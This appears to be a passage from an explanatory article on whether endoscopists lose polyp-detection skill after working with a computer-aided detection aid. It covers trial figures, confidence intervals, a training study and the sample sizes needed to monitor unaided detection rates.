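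| Endoscopists | Before | With the aid | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. The inexperienced group's apparent improvement disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the endoscopists. But the results don't rule out a loss of skill. The experienced group's confidence interval runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise. Three of its six endoscopists found polyps less often afterwards and three found them more often. Some inexperienced endoscopists did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. Doctors at that stage of their careers would also normally be improving, which could hide a loss.

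Learning with an aid might even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with a detection aid later did better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. But they compared only six people, so differences in talent could explain the result.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who supervise AI should regularly do the underlying task without it. In the Norwegian trial, this would have made little difference to the experienced endoscopists' patients, because the aid didn't measurably improve those doctors' detection. Without the aid, inexperienced endoscopists would have found a polyp in seven or eight fewer of every 100 patients, so they would do better to practise on recorded examinations.

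Unaided sessions also let a department check whether skills are declining. To reliably identify a fall in the detection rate from 30% to 25%, it would need about 1,250 unaided colonoscopies from before the aid was introduced and as many from afterwards. A single endoscopist would take years to do that many, so the department should pool everyone's results. If one person's rate falls, the department should treat that as a reason to watch them work, not as proof that they have lost skill.
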